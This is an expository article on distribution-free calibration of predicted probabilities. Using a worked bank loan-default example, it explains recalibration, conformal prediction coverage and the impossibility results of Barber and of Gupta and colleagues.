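# Distribution-free guarantees for calibrated probabilities: what it means for a predicted probability to be valid

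## Probabilities for single events and what calibration asks of them

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as rain tomorrow, a patient's recovery, or a borrower's failure to repay. Lenders, insurers and doctors now act on such forecasts from statistical models. Forecasts are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Distribution-free calibration is the branch of statistics that studies when forecasts can have guarantees that hold whatever process produced the data. The idea of calibration comes from meteorologists who wanted to check rain forecasts. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated.

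### A bank and its applicants

Suppose a bank wants to know each loan applicant's chance of default. The label Y, the outcome to be predicted, is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 if the applicant repays. The features X are everything the bank records about the applicant before it decides whether to lend. A model trained on past loans turns X into a score f(X) between 0 and 1.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) argue in *Distribution-free binary classification* that reading a score of 0.25 as a 25% chance of default is unfounded without strong assumptions about the data. They warn that treating raw scores as probabilities can mislead the bank and be unfair to the applicant.

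The bank would like to know the individual probability π(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of default given all the applicant's recorded features. No one can observe this probability, only the outcome Y, which is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. If many applicants shared exactly the same features, the bank could estimate the probability from the fraction who defaulted. But when the features include income to the dollar, age, postcode and payment history, each applicant's combination is usually unique.

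The usual way around this is to count in a larger group. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes estimating the chance that a woman called Alice dies within a year by choosing a group that contains her and has many members in the data, then using the group's death rate. Angelina Jolie's doctors, who put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably did much the same with women who carry her gene mutation. But Alice belongs to many groups with different rates, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem.

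An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the bank records only whether an applicant has a steady income and whether they already have high debts. Suppose also that the 1,000 applicants in the table below mirror the whole population exactly, so that the shares shown are the true rates.

| Income and existing debts | Applicants | Defaults | π(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debts | 600 | 12 | 2% |
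| Steady income, high debts | 200 | 28 | 14% |
| Irregular income, low debts | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Irregular income, high debts | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Even here, π(X) depends on what the bank records about the applicant. Suppose the bank starts asking about home ownership, and the 100 applicants with irregular income and low debts turn out to be 50 owners with 3 defaults and 50 tenants with 13. An owner's individual probability falls from 16% to 6%, though nothing about the owner has changed. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks whether such values would settle on some "deep" risk as one added more information about a person. He finds little evidence that they would, and little prospect of getting any, because the set of people who match on every detail eventually shrinks to that person alone.

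### Checking scores against outcomes

Dawid's response is to judge forecasts against what happened, with no commitment to the existence of a true probability for each case. That is what calibration does. A score is perfectly calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

Since Y is 0 or 1, its average in a group is the group's default rate. So the equation means that among applicants with the same score, the default rate equals that score.

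Suppose the bank's model gives a score of 0.05 to applicants with steady income and low debts, 0.25 to both middle groups, and 0.60 to those with irregular income and high debts. Checking calibration takes one line for each score.

| Score | Applicants | Defaults | True default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 300 | 44 | 14.7% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 44 | 44% |

Predicted and actual defaults differ on every line, so the model is not calibrated. Its scores are all too high, and they add up to 165 expected defaults (30 + 75 + 60), but 100 occurred. A weaker test, which Dawid calls overall calibration, compares only these totals. A model can pass it while scoring one group too low and another too high if the errors cancel, so perfect calibration requires agreement at every score.

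### Calibrated forecasters who disagree

Perfect calibration is still a weak requirement. The four methods below assign probabilities to the same 1,000 applicants. The first ignores the features and gives everyone the overall rate, the next two use one feature each, and the last gives each applicant π(X).

| Income and existing debts | Overall rate | Income only | Debts only | π(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
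| Steady income, low debts | 10% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Steady income, high debts | 10% | 5% | 24% | 14% |
| Irregular income, low debts | 10% | 30% | 4% | 16% |
| Irregular income, high debts | 10% | 30% | 24% | 44% |

All four forecasters are perfectly calibrated. For instance, 40 of the 800 applicants with steady income default (5%), as do 60 of the 200 with irregular income (30%). Yet an applicant with irregular income and low debts gets a prediction of 10%, 30%, 4% or 16%, depending on which forecaster the bank uses. Calibration alone cannot determine which of these is the applicant's own probability of default.

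Dawid gives a starker example from weather forecasting. If it rains exactly every other day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who knows each day's outcome in advance and announces 0% or 100% accordingly.

These forecasters differ in sharpness, the extent to which predicted probabilities vary from case to case instead of staying near the overall rate. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce sharp forecasts by announcing 0 or 1 at random.

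*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) defines an exact way to compare calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if some randomised rule can turn A's forecasts into calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's. The least refined forecaster always gives the overall rate, and the most refined always gives 0 or 1 and is always right.

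Many pairs of forecasts cannot be ranked, including the income-only and debts-only forecasts. Mixing calibrated forecasts amounts to averaging them, so the result always lies within their range. Mixing the income-only values of 5% and 30% therefore cannot produce the debts-only forecast's 4%, and mixing the debts-only values of 4% and 24% cannot produce the income-only forecast's 30%.

Both rank below π(X), and so does every other calibrated forecast that uses only the recorded features. This is because a calibrated forecast equals the default rate among the applicants who receive it, which is the average of π(X) over that group. Averaging cannot make the values more spread out.

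The bank's profits show what each quality is worth. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit on a loan that the borrower repays and loses 4 on a default. Lending is then profitable on average when the chance of default is below 20%. A bank that knows only the overall rate lends to everyone and makes 900 − 400 = 500. With the debts-only forecast it lends to 700 applicants and makes 560, with the income-only forecast it lends to 800 and makes 600, and with π(X) it turns down only the last group and makes 620. In each case the bank could have calculated its profit in advance from the forecasts. For example, 800 loans at a 5% chance of default have an expected profit of 800 × (0.95 − 0.20) = 600, which matches the actual profit.

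The raw scores do not meet this requirement. A bank using them would lend only to the 600 applicants who score 0.05 and would expect 450, when the true figure is 540.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves the general version. Calibrated predictions are enough to work out how many events will occur, though not which ones. This count is enough to predict the total payoff of a policy if the predictions are calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes. If a bank's loans differ in size and defaults cluster among the large ones, a forecast can be perfectly calibrated over all applicants and still misstate the bank's profit.

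### Every calibrated forecast is a rate within a group

The four columns of the table follow one recipe. Each sorts the applicants into cells (one cell, two, two and four) and gives everybody in a cell the cell's true default rate. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that there is no other way to be perfectly calibrated. In their Proposition 1, f is perfectly calibrated if and only if there is some function g of the features such that, for almost every x,

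f(x) = E[Y | g(X) = g(x)].

The function g does the sorting: two applicants share a cell when g takes the same value for both.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If f is calibrated, let g be f itself, so that the cells are the groups with equal forecasts, and the equation turns into the definition of calibration. For the other direction, suppose that f gives each cell its true rate. Several cells may happen to share a rate, say 14%, and then everyone in them receives the same forecast. But if the default rate is 14% in each of those cells, it is 14% in all of them together. In symbols,

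E[Y | f(X)] = E[ E[Y | g(X)] | f(X) ] = E[f(X) | f(X)] = f(X).

The first step averages in two stages, within cells and then across them, and it is legitimate because the cell determines the forecast.

The two extreme forecasters correspond to the two extreme choices of g. A constant g puts everyone in one cell and yields the overall rate, while g(x) = x gives each combination of features its own cell and yields π(X).

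Calibration thus involves two steps, partitioning the cases into cells and estimating the rate in each cell by counting. A finer partition can make the predictions sharper, but it leaves fewer cases in each cell, so the estimated rates are less accurate. If the true rate in a cell is 16% and the bank has 100 past applicants there, the observed rate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points; with 10 applicants, it will typically be off by about 12. A finite set of records does not determine any rate exactly, even the overall rate, so perfect calibration is unattainable in practice. A realistic guarantee has to allow a gap of up to ε between the predicted and true rates, and a small probability α that the gap is larger.

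Gupta and colleagues observe that a trained model often partitions the inputs decently even when its scores are far off, because higher scores tend to go with higher true rates. The bank's model, for example, ranks its three groups correctly but gets every number wrong.

### Recalibration

The natural way to fix a miscalibrated model is to keep its grouping of cases and replace the probability it gives each group. Dawid's 1982 paper traces this suggestion back at least to the statistician David Cox in 1958. If it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster announces 30%, we can treat that forecaster's 30% as 20%. Statisticians now call this recalibration, or post-hoc calibration.

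The bank trains the model f on one set of loans and then keeps it fixed. It uses a second set, the calibration data, to learn a map m from the model's scores to new probabilities. This set consists of n cases (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) with known labels, none of which were used in training. For a new applicant with features Xₙ₊₁ and an unknown label Yₙ₊₁, the bank reports the probability m(f(Xₙ₊₁)).

The separation matters because a flexible model fits its training labels closely, so its scores match those labels better than they will match the next applicant's label.

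In the example, the correct map sends 0.05 to 2%, 0.25 to 14.7% and 0.60 to 44%. The bank then also lends to the middle groups, and its profit rises from 540 to 620.

That map is easy to find because there are only three scores. Most models give nearly every applicant a different score, so the bank must assume something about the shape of m or pool neighbouring scores into bins. Platt scaling assumes a shape. It replaces a score z by 1/(1 + e^−(a + b·log(z/(1−z)))) and chooses a and b by logistic regression on the calibration data. As long as b is positive, different scores receive different probabilities, so the model's partition doesn't change. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that because the method has only two parameters, it needs less calibration data than more flexible methods but may fit less well when data are plentiful.

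### What "distribution-free" means

Inferring anything about the next applicant from past ones requires an assumption about how they are related. The usual assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution P over features and labels.

Exchangeability is weaker than the i.i.d. assumption and requires only that every ordering of the cases be equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. So do loans that an auditor pulls in random order from a closed file, although they are dependent, since each default found leaves fewer in the file. Mixtures of exchangeable distributions also qualify. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the economy is good or bad, and applicants are i.i.d. given the result. Early defaults are then evidence of a bad economy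 and raise the chance that the next applicant defaults, so the cases are dependent, but every ordering is still equally likely.

A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution P, given only i.i.d. or exchangeable cases. The bank need not assume that default risk rises smoothly with debt or follows a logistic curve. For recalibration, the guarantee must usually hold for every model as well. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, test their methods on a credit-default dataset and require the guarantee to hold for every score function and every distribution. A badly trained model may make the bank's predictions less sharp, but the guarantee still holds. The i.i.d. assumption remains necessary, and a bank that collects its calibration data in a boom and lends in a recession violates it. The guarantee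 then no longer applies, because "every distribution" means any single distribution that all the cases share.

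## What a guarantee of validity says

A distribution-free guarantee is a probability statement about a procedure. The procedure takes the calibration data and a new case and returns something about the new case, such as a set of labels, a probability or an interval. The statement has the form

P(the output is correct) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution P.

The guarantee holds for any distribution P. Each run of the procedure uses n fresh calibration cases and one new case drawn from P, while P and the model f stay fixed. Over many runs, the output is correct at least a fraction 1 − α of the time.

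Confidence intervals have the same form of guarantee. A 95% interval for a country's default rate comes from a procedure that covers the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is. The stated probability of a Bayesian credible interval holds only under the chosen prior.

A guarantee of validity is useful only if the outputs are also precise, because vague outputs are easily valid. A bank that predicts "this applicant will either default or repay" is always right, and Gupta and colleagues point out that every forecast is within ε = 1 of the true rate.

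### Three targets

Whether an output is correct depends on which quantity it is meant to describe. For example, the bank's model might give a score of 0.25 to an applicant with a steady income and high debts. The bank could try to estimate any of three quantities correctly.

| Target | Value for this applicant | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The label Y | 0 or 1, unknown until the loan ends | Prediction set |
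| The default rate among applicants with the same score | 14.7% | Calibration |
| The individual probability π(X) | 14% | Interval for π(X) |

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) contrasts prediction with tasks such as sorting numbers, where everyone agrees on the correct answer. The obvious standard for a prediction is π(X), but it is the hardest to meet, because no method can give short distribution-free intervals for it when almost every applicant has a unique set of features.

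### Prediction sets and the proof of coverage

A prediction set C(X) is a set of labels built to contain the true one with a stated probability:

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

With two labels, a prediction set can be {0}, {1}, {0, 1} or empty. The standard way to build these sets is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, building on work by Gammerman, Vovk and others in the late 1990s.

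The method needs a function s(x, y) that is large when label y fits badly with what the model expects for features x. Statisticians call this a conformal score, but we call it the misfit to avoid confusion with the model's own score. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. An applicant with a 0.25 predicted probability of default has a misfit of 0.75 if they default and 0.25 if they repay.

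1. For each calibration case, compute the misfit Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ).
2. Sort the n misfits and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
3. Give the new applicant the set of all labels y for which s(Xₙ₊₁, y) ≤ q.

If k is larger than n, the set contains both labels. For α = 0.1, this happens when the bank has fewer than nine calibration cases.

These sets have coverage of at least 1 − α whenever the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. To prove this, let Sₙ₊₁ be the misfit of the new applicant with their true label. The bank cannot compute Sₙ₊₁ yet, but the true label is in the set exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q.

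Suppose that no two misfits are equal, and line up all n + 1 of them from smallest to largest. The new misfit is at most q, the k-th smallest of the others, exactly when it stands in one of the first k places. Since the model is fixed, the function s treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the misfits are exchangeable too. The new one is therefore equally likely to stand in any of the n + 1 places, and

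P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). If some misfits are equal, the bank can imagine breaking the ties at random, which makes the new misfit's rank uniform again. The set includes every label whose misfit equals q, however the ties are broken, so ties can only raise the coverage. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) uses the same random tie-breaking to show that k is the smallest rank that works for every distribution.

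The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model produces large misfits even for true labels, which raises the threshold and puts more labels in the sets.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest misfit, and without ties the coverage is exactly 90%. If the bank had 100 calibration cases, using the 90th smallest misfit would give a coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%. The rule takes the 91st instead because it uses n + 1 rather than n.

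Setting aside calibration data leaves less for training. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both training and calibration. It adds the new applicant to the training data with each possible label in turn, retraining the model each time. With two labels, the bank would train two models for every applicant. Because of this extra training, the split version is more common in practice, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues.

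### Coverage after a single calibration

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as applicants. But a bank usually calibrates once and then applies the same threshold to thousands of people, so it cares about the coverage among future applicants given its particular calibration set.

For i.i.d. cases with continuous misfits, this coverage has a known distribution. Let F(t) be the probability that a new misfit is at most t. The coverage is then F(q). Applying F to the misfits turns them into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps their order, so the coverage has the same distribution as the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers. This is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.90 and standard deviation about 0.03. Nearly half of all calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%.

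The bank can remedy this by collecting more calibration data or by raising the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically give coverage between 88% and 92%. If the bank instead sets the threshold at the 94th smallest of its 99 misfits, coverage falls below 90% for only about 6% of calibration sets, but the prediction sets are larger and average coverage is 94%.

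### Why sets are a poor substitute for probabilities

Suppose the bank uses its 1,000 applicants as calibration data and asks for 90% sets. The threshold comes out at 0.60, with these results for new applicants:

| Score | Share of applicants | True default rate | Prediction set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 2% | {0} | 98% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 14.7% | {0} | 85.3% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 44% | {0, 1} | 100% |

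Overall coverage is 94.4%, above the target because 56 of the calibration cases tie at the threshold. But applicants with scores of 0.05 and 0.25 receive the same set, although the 0.25 group defaults seven times as often. If a default cost the bank 9 units instead of 4, lending would be profitable only if the chance of default were below 10%. The bank should then lend to the 0.05 group and turn down the 0.25 group, but the sets do not distinguish them.

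The errors also fall unevenly. Of every 100 applicants who will default, 56 receive the set {0}. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme case with 90% overall coverage, in which the sets always contain the true label for 90% of the population and never for the other 10%.

They also describe a repair that computes a separate threshold for each label, which guarantees 90% coverage among defaulters and among repayers. For this bank, the repaired sets are no better than the original ones. The 900 applicants with scores of 0.05 and 0.25 now receive {0, 1}, and the 100 with a score of 0.60 receive {1}, although 56 of them will repay.

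A better model would help here, but not when the outcome itself is hard to predict. Suppose every applicant's probability is 0.5. A set with one label is then right half the time, and {0, 1} is always right. If a share a of applicants receives {0, 1}, coverage is at most a + (1 − a)/2, so 90% coverage requires giving {0, 1} to at least 80% of applicants, even if the bank has unlimited data. A calibrated forecast of 0.5 would give each applicant's true risk.

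Conformal prediction can build the same sets from a p-value for each candidate label, which is easy to misread as the label's probability. The p-value is the share of the n + 1 misfits that are at least as large as the candidate's, and the set keeps the labels whose p-value exceeds α. For an applicant with a score of 0.25, default has a misfit of 0.75. Among the 1,000 calibration cases, 56 have a misfit at least that large, so the p-value is 57/1,001, or 5.7%. The actual default rate for such applicants is 14.7%. The two differ because the p-value measures how unusual a default would look among all applicants, not how likely this applicant is to default.

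Decisions usually need the probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes a decision maker who treats the forecast p as the individual probability that the label is 1 and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The decision maker can do this if the forecast is calibrated. For example, a bank can lend whenever p is below 20%, but it can't apply that rule if it only has the set {0, 1}.

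The difference is easy to miss because researchers in conformal prediction often call the step that computes the threshold "calibration". MAPIE is a Python library for both conformal prediction and probability calibration, and its documentation page *Calibration* uses "conformalization" for that step where possible.

### Marginal and conditional calibration guarantees

For calibration, the target is the rate E[Y | h(X)], where h(x) = m(f(x)) is the probability that the bank reports after recalibration. The gap is the absolute difference between this rate and h(X). The bank learns m from the calibration data, so h changes when those data change.

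Gupta and Ramdas distinguish two guarantees. A recalibration method has a marginal calibration guarantee, with tolerance ε and failure probability α, if

P( |E[Y | h(X)] − h(X)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

for every model f and every distribution P. The probability is over both the calibration data and the new case. The method has a conditional calibration guarantee if

P( |E[Y | h(X) = r] − r| ≤ ε for every value r that h takes ) ≥ 1 − α,

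again for every f and P. Here the probability is over the calibration data alone, because the new case has dropped out: the condition covers every predicted value at once.

A marginal guarantee with α = 0.1 can hold in very different situations. Every calibration set might produce a forecast that is badly off for 10% of applicants, or nine calibration sets in ten might produce a forecast that is accurate for everyone while the tenth produces one that is wrong for everyone. A conditional guarantee rules out the first situation, so a bank that calibrates once can be 90% confident that all its reported probabilities are within ε of the true rates. It also implies the marginal guarantee, because if all the reported probabilities are within ε of the true rates, the new applicant's is too.

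The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps in one number:

ECE(h) = E |E[Y | h(X)] − h(X)|.

The ECE averages the gaps over new cases with h held fixed, so it is a property of one forecast and involves no tolerance or failure probability. Some authors square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

Gupta and Ramdas illustrate the definitions with a forecast that takes only two values.

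| Predicted probability | Share of cases | True rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, and the squared version gives about 0.114. The marginal condition holds with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, since the gap is 0.1 for 90% of cases. The conditional one requires ε = 0.2, because it must also hold for the cases with a predicted probability of 0.8. If these were loan applicants, the 10% that the marginal condition leaves out would be the ones the bank considers riskiest.

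The ECE is closely related to the marginal guarantee. If we plot the probability that the gap exceeds ε against ε from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is the expected ECE. In the example, the gap exceeds ε in all cases until ε reaches 0.1, and then in 10% of cases until ε reaches 0.2, so the area is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11.

The bank's raw scores have gaps of 3, 10.3 and 16 percentage points in groups that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of applicants. The ECE is therefore 0.018 + 0.031 + 0.016 = 0.065.

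If every gap is at most ε, the ECE is at most ε. A small ECE does not guarantee that every gap is small, because a large error in a small group adds little to the average. For example, a forecast that is off by 50 points for 1% of applicants and exact for the rest has an ECE of only 0.005. Estimating the ECE from data is also difficult.

### Calibration as a confidence interval

A calibration guarantee can also be written as a confidence interval for the rate among cases with the same score. Let C be a rule that assigns an interval C(z) to each score z. Gupta and colleagues call it a confidence interval with respect to f if

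P( E[Y | f(X)] ∈ C(f(X)) ) ≥ 1 − α.

Their Theorem 1 connects such intervals with calibration in both directions. Suppose first that the gap between f(X) and the true rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. Then the interval from f(X) − ε to f(X) + ε contains the true rate with the same probability, because the two events are identical. A bank that reports 15% with a tolerance of 3 points has in effect reported an interval from 12% to 18%.

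For the other direction, suppose the bank has a confidence interval C for each score, and let ε be half the length of the longest one. The bank replaces each score with the midpoint of its interval. If no two scores have the same midpoint, the groups of applicants stay the same, and so do their true rates. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, the midpoint is within ε of that rate. The midpoints therefore satisfy the calibration condition with tolerance ε.

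Gupta and colleagues state the converse for all confidence intervals, but it can fail when the intervals for two scores share a midpoint. Suppose that 90% of applicants have one score and a true default rate of 0.6, the other 10% have another score and a true rate of 1.0, and the bank assigns the interval [0.4, 0.6] to both. The interval contains the true rate for 90% of applicants, so it is a valid 90% confidence interval, and ε is 0.1. The midpoint is 0.5 for everyone, which merges the two groups into one with a default rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64. The gap is therefore 0.14 for every applicant, which is larger than ε.

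The published proof fails where it averages over scores with the same midpoint. It assumes that every interval in the average contains its true rate, when only the current applicant's interval needs to.

The result can be recovered in two cases. First, if all the intervals contain their true rates at once, merging groups with the same midpoint does not break the guarantee, because an average of rates within ε of the midpoint is also within ε of it. Intervals that hold simultaneously with probability 1 − α therefore give a conditional calibration guarantee, whether or not they share midpoints. Second, if there are finitely many scores, the bank can shift one of two equal midpoints slightly, which keeps the groups separate and barely changes ε.

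Any limit on how short these intervals can be therefore also limits calibration. This matters most for a model that gives a different score to every combination of features. All applicants with the same score then have the same features, so the default rate at that score is π(X), and a confidence interval for the rate is also a confidence interval for the individual probability.

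## Why no method can pin down every individual's probability

The bank would ideally have a short interval for each applicant's probability of default. It could then report that one applicant's chance of default is between 12% and 18%, and that its intervals contain the true probability for at least 90% of applicants. Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that distribution-free intervals of this kind cannot be short unless applicants' features repeat or nearly all outcomes are predictable. The proof builds on *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005).

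The bank wants a rule C, learned from n labelled cases, such that

P(π(Xₙ₊₁) ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution P.

This is a modest request, because the coverage is only an average over applicants. Even so, the bank cannot have it cheaply.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

In a hypothetical coin-flip world, every applicant has a default probability of exactly 0.5. In a hypothetical settled world, the features determine the outcome. Someone has flipped a coin in advance for each possible combination of features, and anyone with that combination defaults if the coin came up heads and repays otherwise. There, π(x) is always 0 or 1, with no pattern across combinations of features.

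Suppose the bank has 10,000 past loans and no two borrowers share the same features. In the coin-flip world, the outcomes are independent fair coin flips. The outcomes in the settled world look the same, because the bank sees the result of each advance flip only once. The bank could tell the worlds apart only if features repeated, since two borrowers with the same features would always have the same outcome in the settled world but only half the time in the coin-flip world.

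A new applicant arrives with features the bank has never seen. The procedure receives the same kind of data in both worlds, so it produces the same kind of intervals. In the settled world, the interval must contain π(X) at least 90% of the time, and since π(X) is the label itself, the interval must contain the label that often. This holds for every possible set of advance flips, so it also holds on average over them, and therefore in the coin-flip world too.

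But in the coin-flip world no data can help predict the label. As with prediction sets for such labels, intervals can reach 90% coverage only if at least 80% of them include both 0 and 1, and so run from 0 to 1. This is true even for a bank with ten million past loans.

### The theorem and its proof

The argument does not depend on the probability being 0.5. Call a distribution nonatomic if no single combination of features has positive probability, so that two applicants never match exactly. Barber's Theorem 1 states that if C satisfies the requirement above, then

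P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α for every nonatomic distribution P.

A valid confidence interval for the probability is thus also a valid prediction set for the label. This is surprising because, with enough data, an interval for an average is usually much narrower than one for a single noisy outcome.

The proof replaces the settled world with a long list of people.

1. Draw M applicants with their labels from P, where M is much larger than n. Because P is nonatomic, no two people on the list share the same features.
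2. Treat the list as a population and draw n + 1 cases from it at random, with replacement. These cases are i.i.d., and in this population each combination of features belongs to one person with one label. The individual probability therefore equals the label. Since C is valid for every distribution, it contains the label with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Now draw the n + 1 cases without replacement. Averaged over all the lists one might have drawn, these are simply n + 1 independent draws from P.
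4. The two ways of drawing differ only when the first picks someone twice, which happens with probability at most n(n + 1)/(2M). So under P the interval contains the label with probability at least 1 − α − n(n + 1)/(2M).

For 1,000 calibration cases and a list of M = 1 billion people, the last term is 0.05%. The list exists only in the proof, so we can make M as large as we like, and the term shrinks toward zero.

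### How long the intervals must be

A short interval can sometimes contain the label with high probability. If every applicant had a 2% chance of default, the interval from 0 to 0.02 would always contain the true probability and would contain the label 98% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if C may be any set of numbers, {0, 0.5, 1} always contains the label and has zero length.

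Barber therefore proves a stronger result by giving each person on the list a probability Z instead of a settled outcome. Z can vary between people in any way, as long as it averages π(x) among people with features x. Each person's label is then 1 with probability Z. The bank's data look the same as before, but each person's individual probability is now Z, so the interval must contain Z with probability at least 1 − α.

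Suppose that every applicant has the same probability t, where t is at most 0.5 and α is below t. Let c(s) be the probability that the interval contains the number s. The expected length of the interval is the area under c between 0 and 1. Now set Z to 0 for a share 1 − 2t of people, and spread it evenly between 0 and 1 for the rest. Its average is 2t × ½ = t, as required, so

1 − α ≤ (1 − 2t)·c(0) + 2t·(expected length) ≤ (1 − 2t) + 2t·(expected length).

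Rearranging gives

expected length ≥ 1 − α/(2t).

If α lies between t and 0.5, spreading Z over a shorter range gives the bound t/(2α) instead. For 90% intervals, the minimum expected lengths are as follows.

| Every applicant's true probability | Minimum expected length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 |

The number of cases n does not appear in the bound, so none of these lengths shrinks with more data.

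Simple but useless procedures attain these lower bounds. When t = 0.5, the bank can ignore its data and report the interval from 0 to 1 for nine applicants in ten and an empty interval for the tenth. When t = 0.1, it can report an interval from 0 to a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. This interval contains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and has average length 0.5. It is a valid 90% interval for any population with an overall default rate of at most 10%. Barber also constructs a distribution-free procedure that groups cases by estimated risk and randomises in a similar way. Its expected length approaches the lower bound whenever the underlying model learns π(x) accurately, so the bound cannot be improved.

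Real applicants differ in risk, and Barber's Theorem 2 covers this case by allocating the allowed 10% of misses so that the expected interval length is as small as possible. Suppose the bank records so much detail that no two applicants match, and the true probabilities are 2%, 14%, 16% and 44% for 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of applicants, as in the earlier example. The minimum expected length is then about 0.30. The allocation that achieves it gives the 2% group intervals with an average length of 0.14 and the 44% group the whole range from 0 to 1.

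Reporting a single estimate for each applicant and a bound on the average error doesn't help either. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with high probability, any such bound must be at least the average of π(X)(1 − π(X)). For these applicants, that average is 7.4 percentage points, while the overall default rate is only 10%.

### From individuals to scores

Calibration concerns the rate among applicants with the same score. If the model gives every applicant a different score, the score behaves like a feature that never repeats. Gupta and colleagues extend Barber's theorem to this case. Their Theorem 2 shows that a distribution-free confidence interval for the rate E[Y | f(X)] must also contain the label with probability at least 1 − α, for every distribution in which no single score has positive probability.

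In a distribution where that rate is 0.5 at every score, the interval misses the rate and the label each with probability at most α, so it contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α. The label is 0 or 1, so an interval containing both the rate and the label has a length of at least 0.5. The expected length is therefore at least 0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α.

This rules out distribution-free guarantees for some of the most popular ways to recalibrate a model. Platt scaling never merges two scores. Neither does temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling with the parameter a fixed at 0, or beta scaling, which uses a more flexible curve. Gupta and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that no such method can be calibrated distribution-free, even asymptotically. Asymptotic calibration means that, for some α below 0.5, the marginal guarantee holds with a tolerance ε that shrinks to 0 as the calibration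 data grow.

To see why, suppose that a method of this kind learns a map m and has a marginal guarantee with tolerance ε.

- The applicants who receive the probability m(z) are exactly those with the score z, so the true default rate is the same for both.
- The guarantee is therefore equivalent to a distribution-free confidence interval for the rate at score z, running from m(z) − ε to m(z) + ε.
- Its length is 2ε, so 2ε ≥ 0.5 − α.

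With α = 0.1, the tolerance must be at least 0.2, no matter how much calibration data there is. A reported 25% would then be compatible with any true rate from 5% to 45%.

Theorem 2 in fact implies that ε must be at least 0.5 for any α below 0.5. All of these intervals have length 2ε, so if ε is below 0.5, none can contain both 0 and 1. When the labels are fair coin flips, such an interval contains the label at most half the time, which is less than the required 1 − α. A bank could get a tolerance of 0.5 by reporting roughly 50% for everyone, so the guarantee is useless.

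The theorem applies to models, such as logistic regression and standard neural networks, whose scores can take every value in some interval. It does not apply to a model with only three possible scores, like the one in our example, because each score comes up repeatedly, so the bank can count the defaults among borrowers who have it.

Platt scaling may still work well on a particular bank's loans, but the theorem rules out a guarantee that it works on every bank's. Separately, the true rates may not follow Platt's curve. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) gives an example in which Platt scaling remains miscalibrated even when fitted to the whole distribution, so unlimited data would not fix it. Theorem 3 does not apply to histogram binning or isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, because both merge scores. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that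 the impossibility extends to every parametric method with continuous output.

### What happens when features repeat

The proof assumes that features never repeat, but a bank's records can take only finitely many values. With only the four groups in our example, the bank could estimate each group's default rate by counting, and its intervals would shrink as it collected data on more loans. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the cases between these two extremes.

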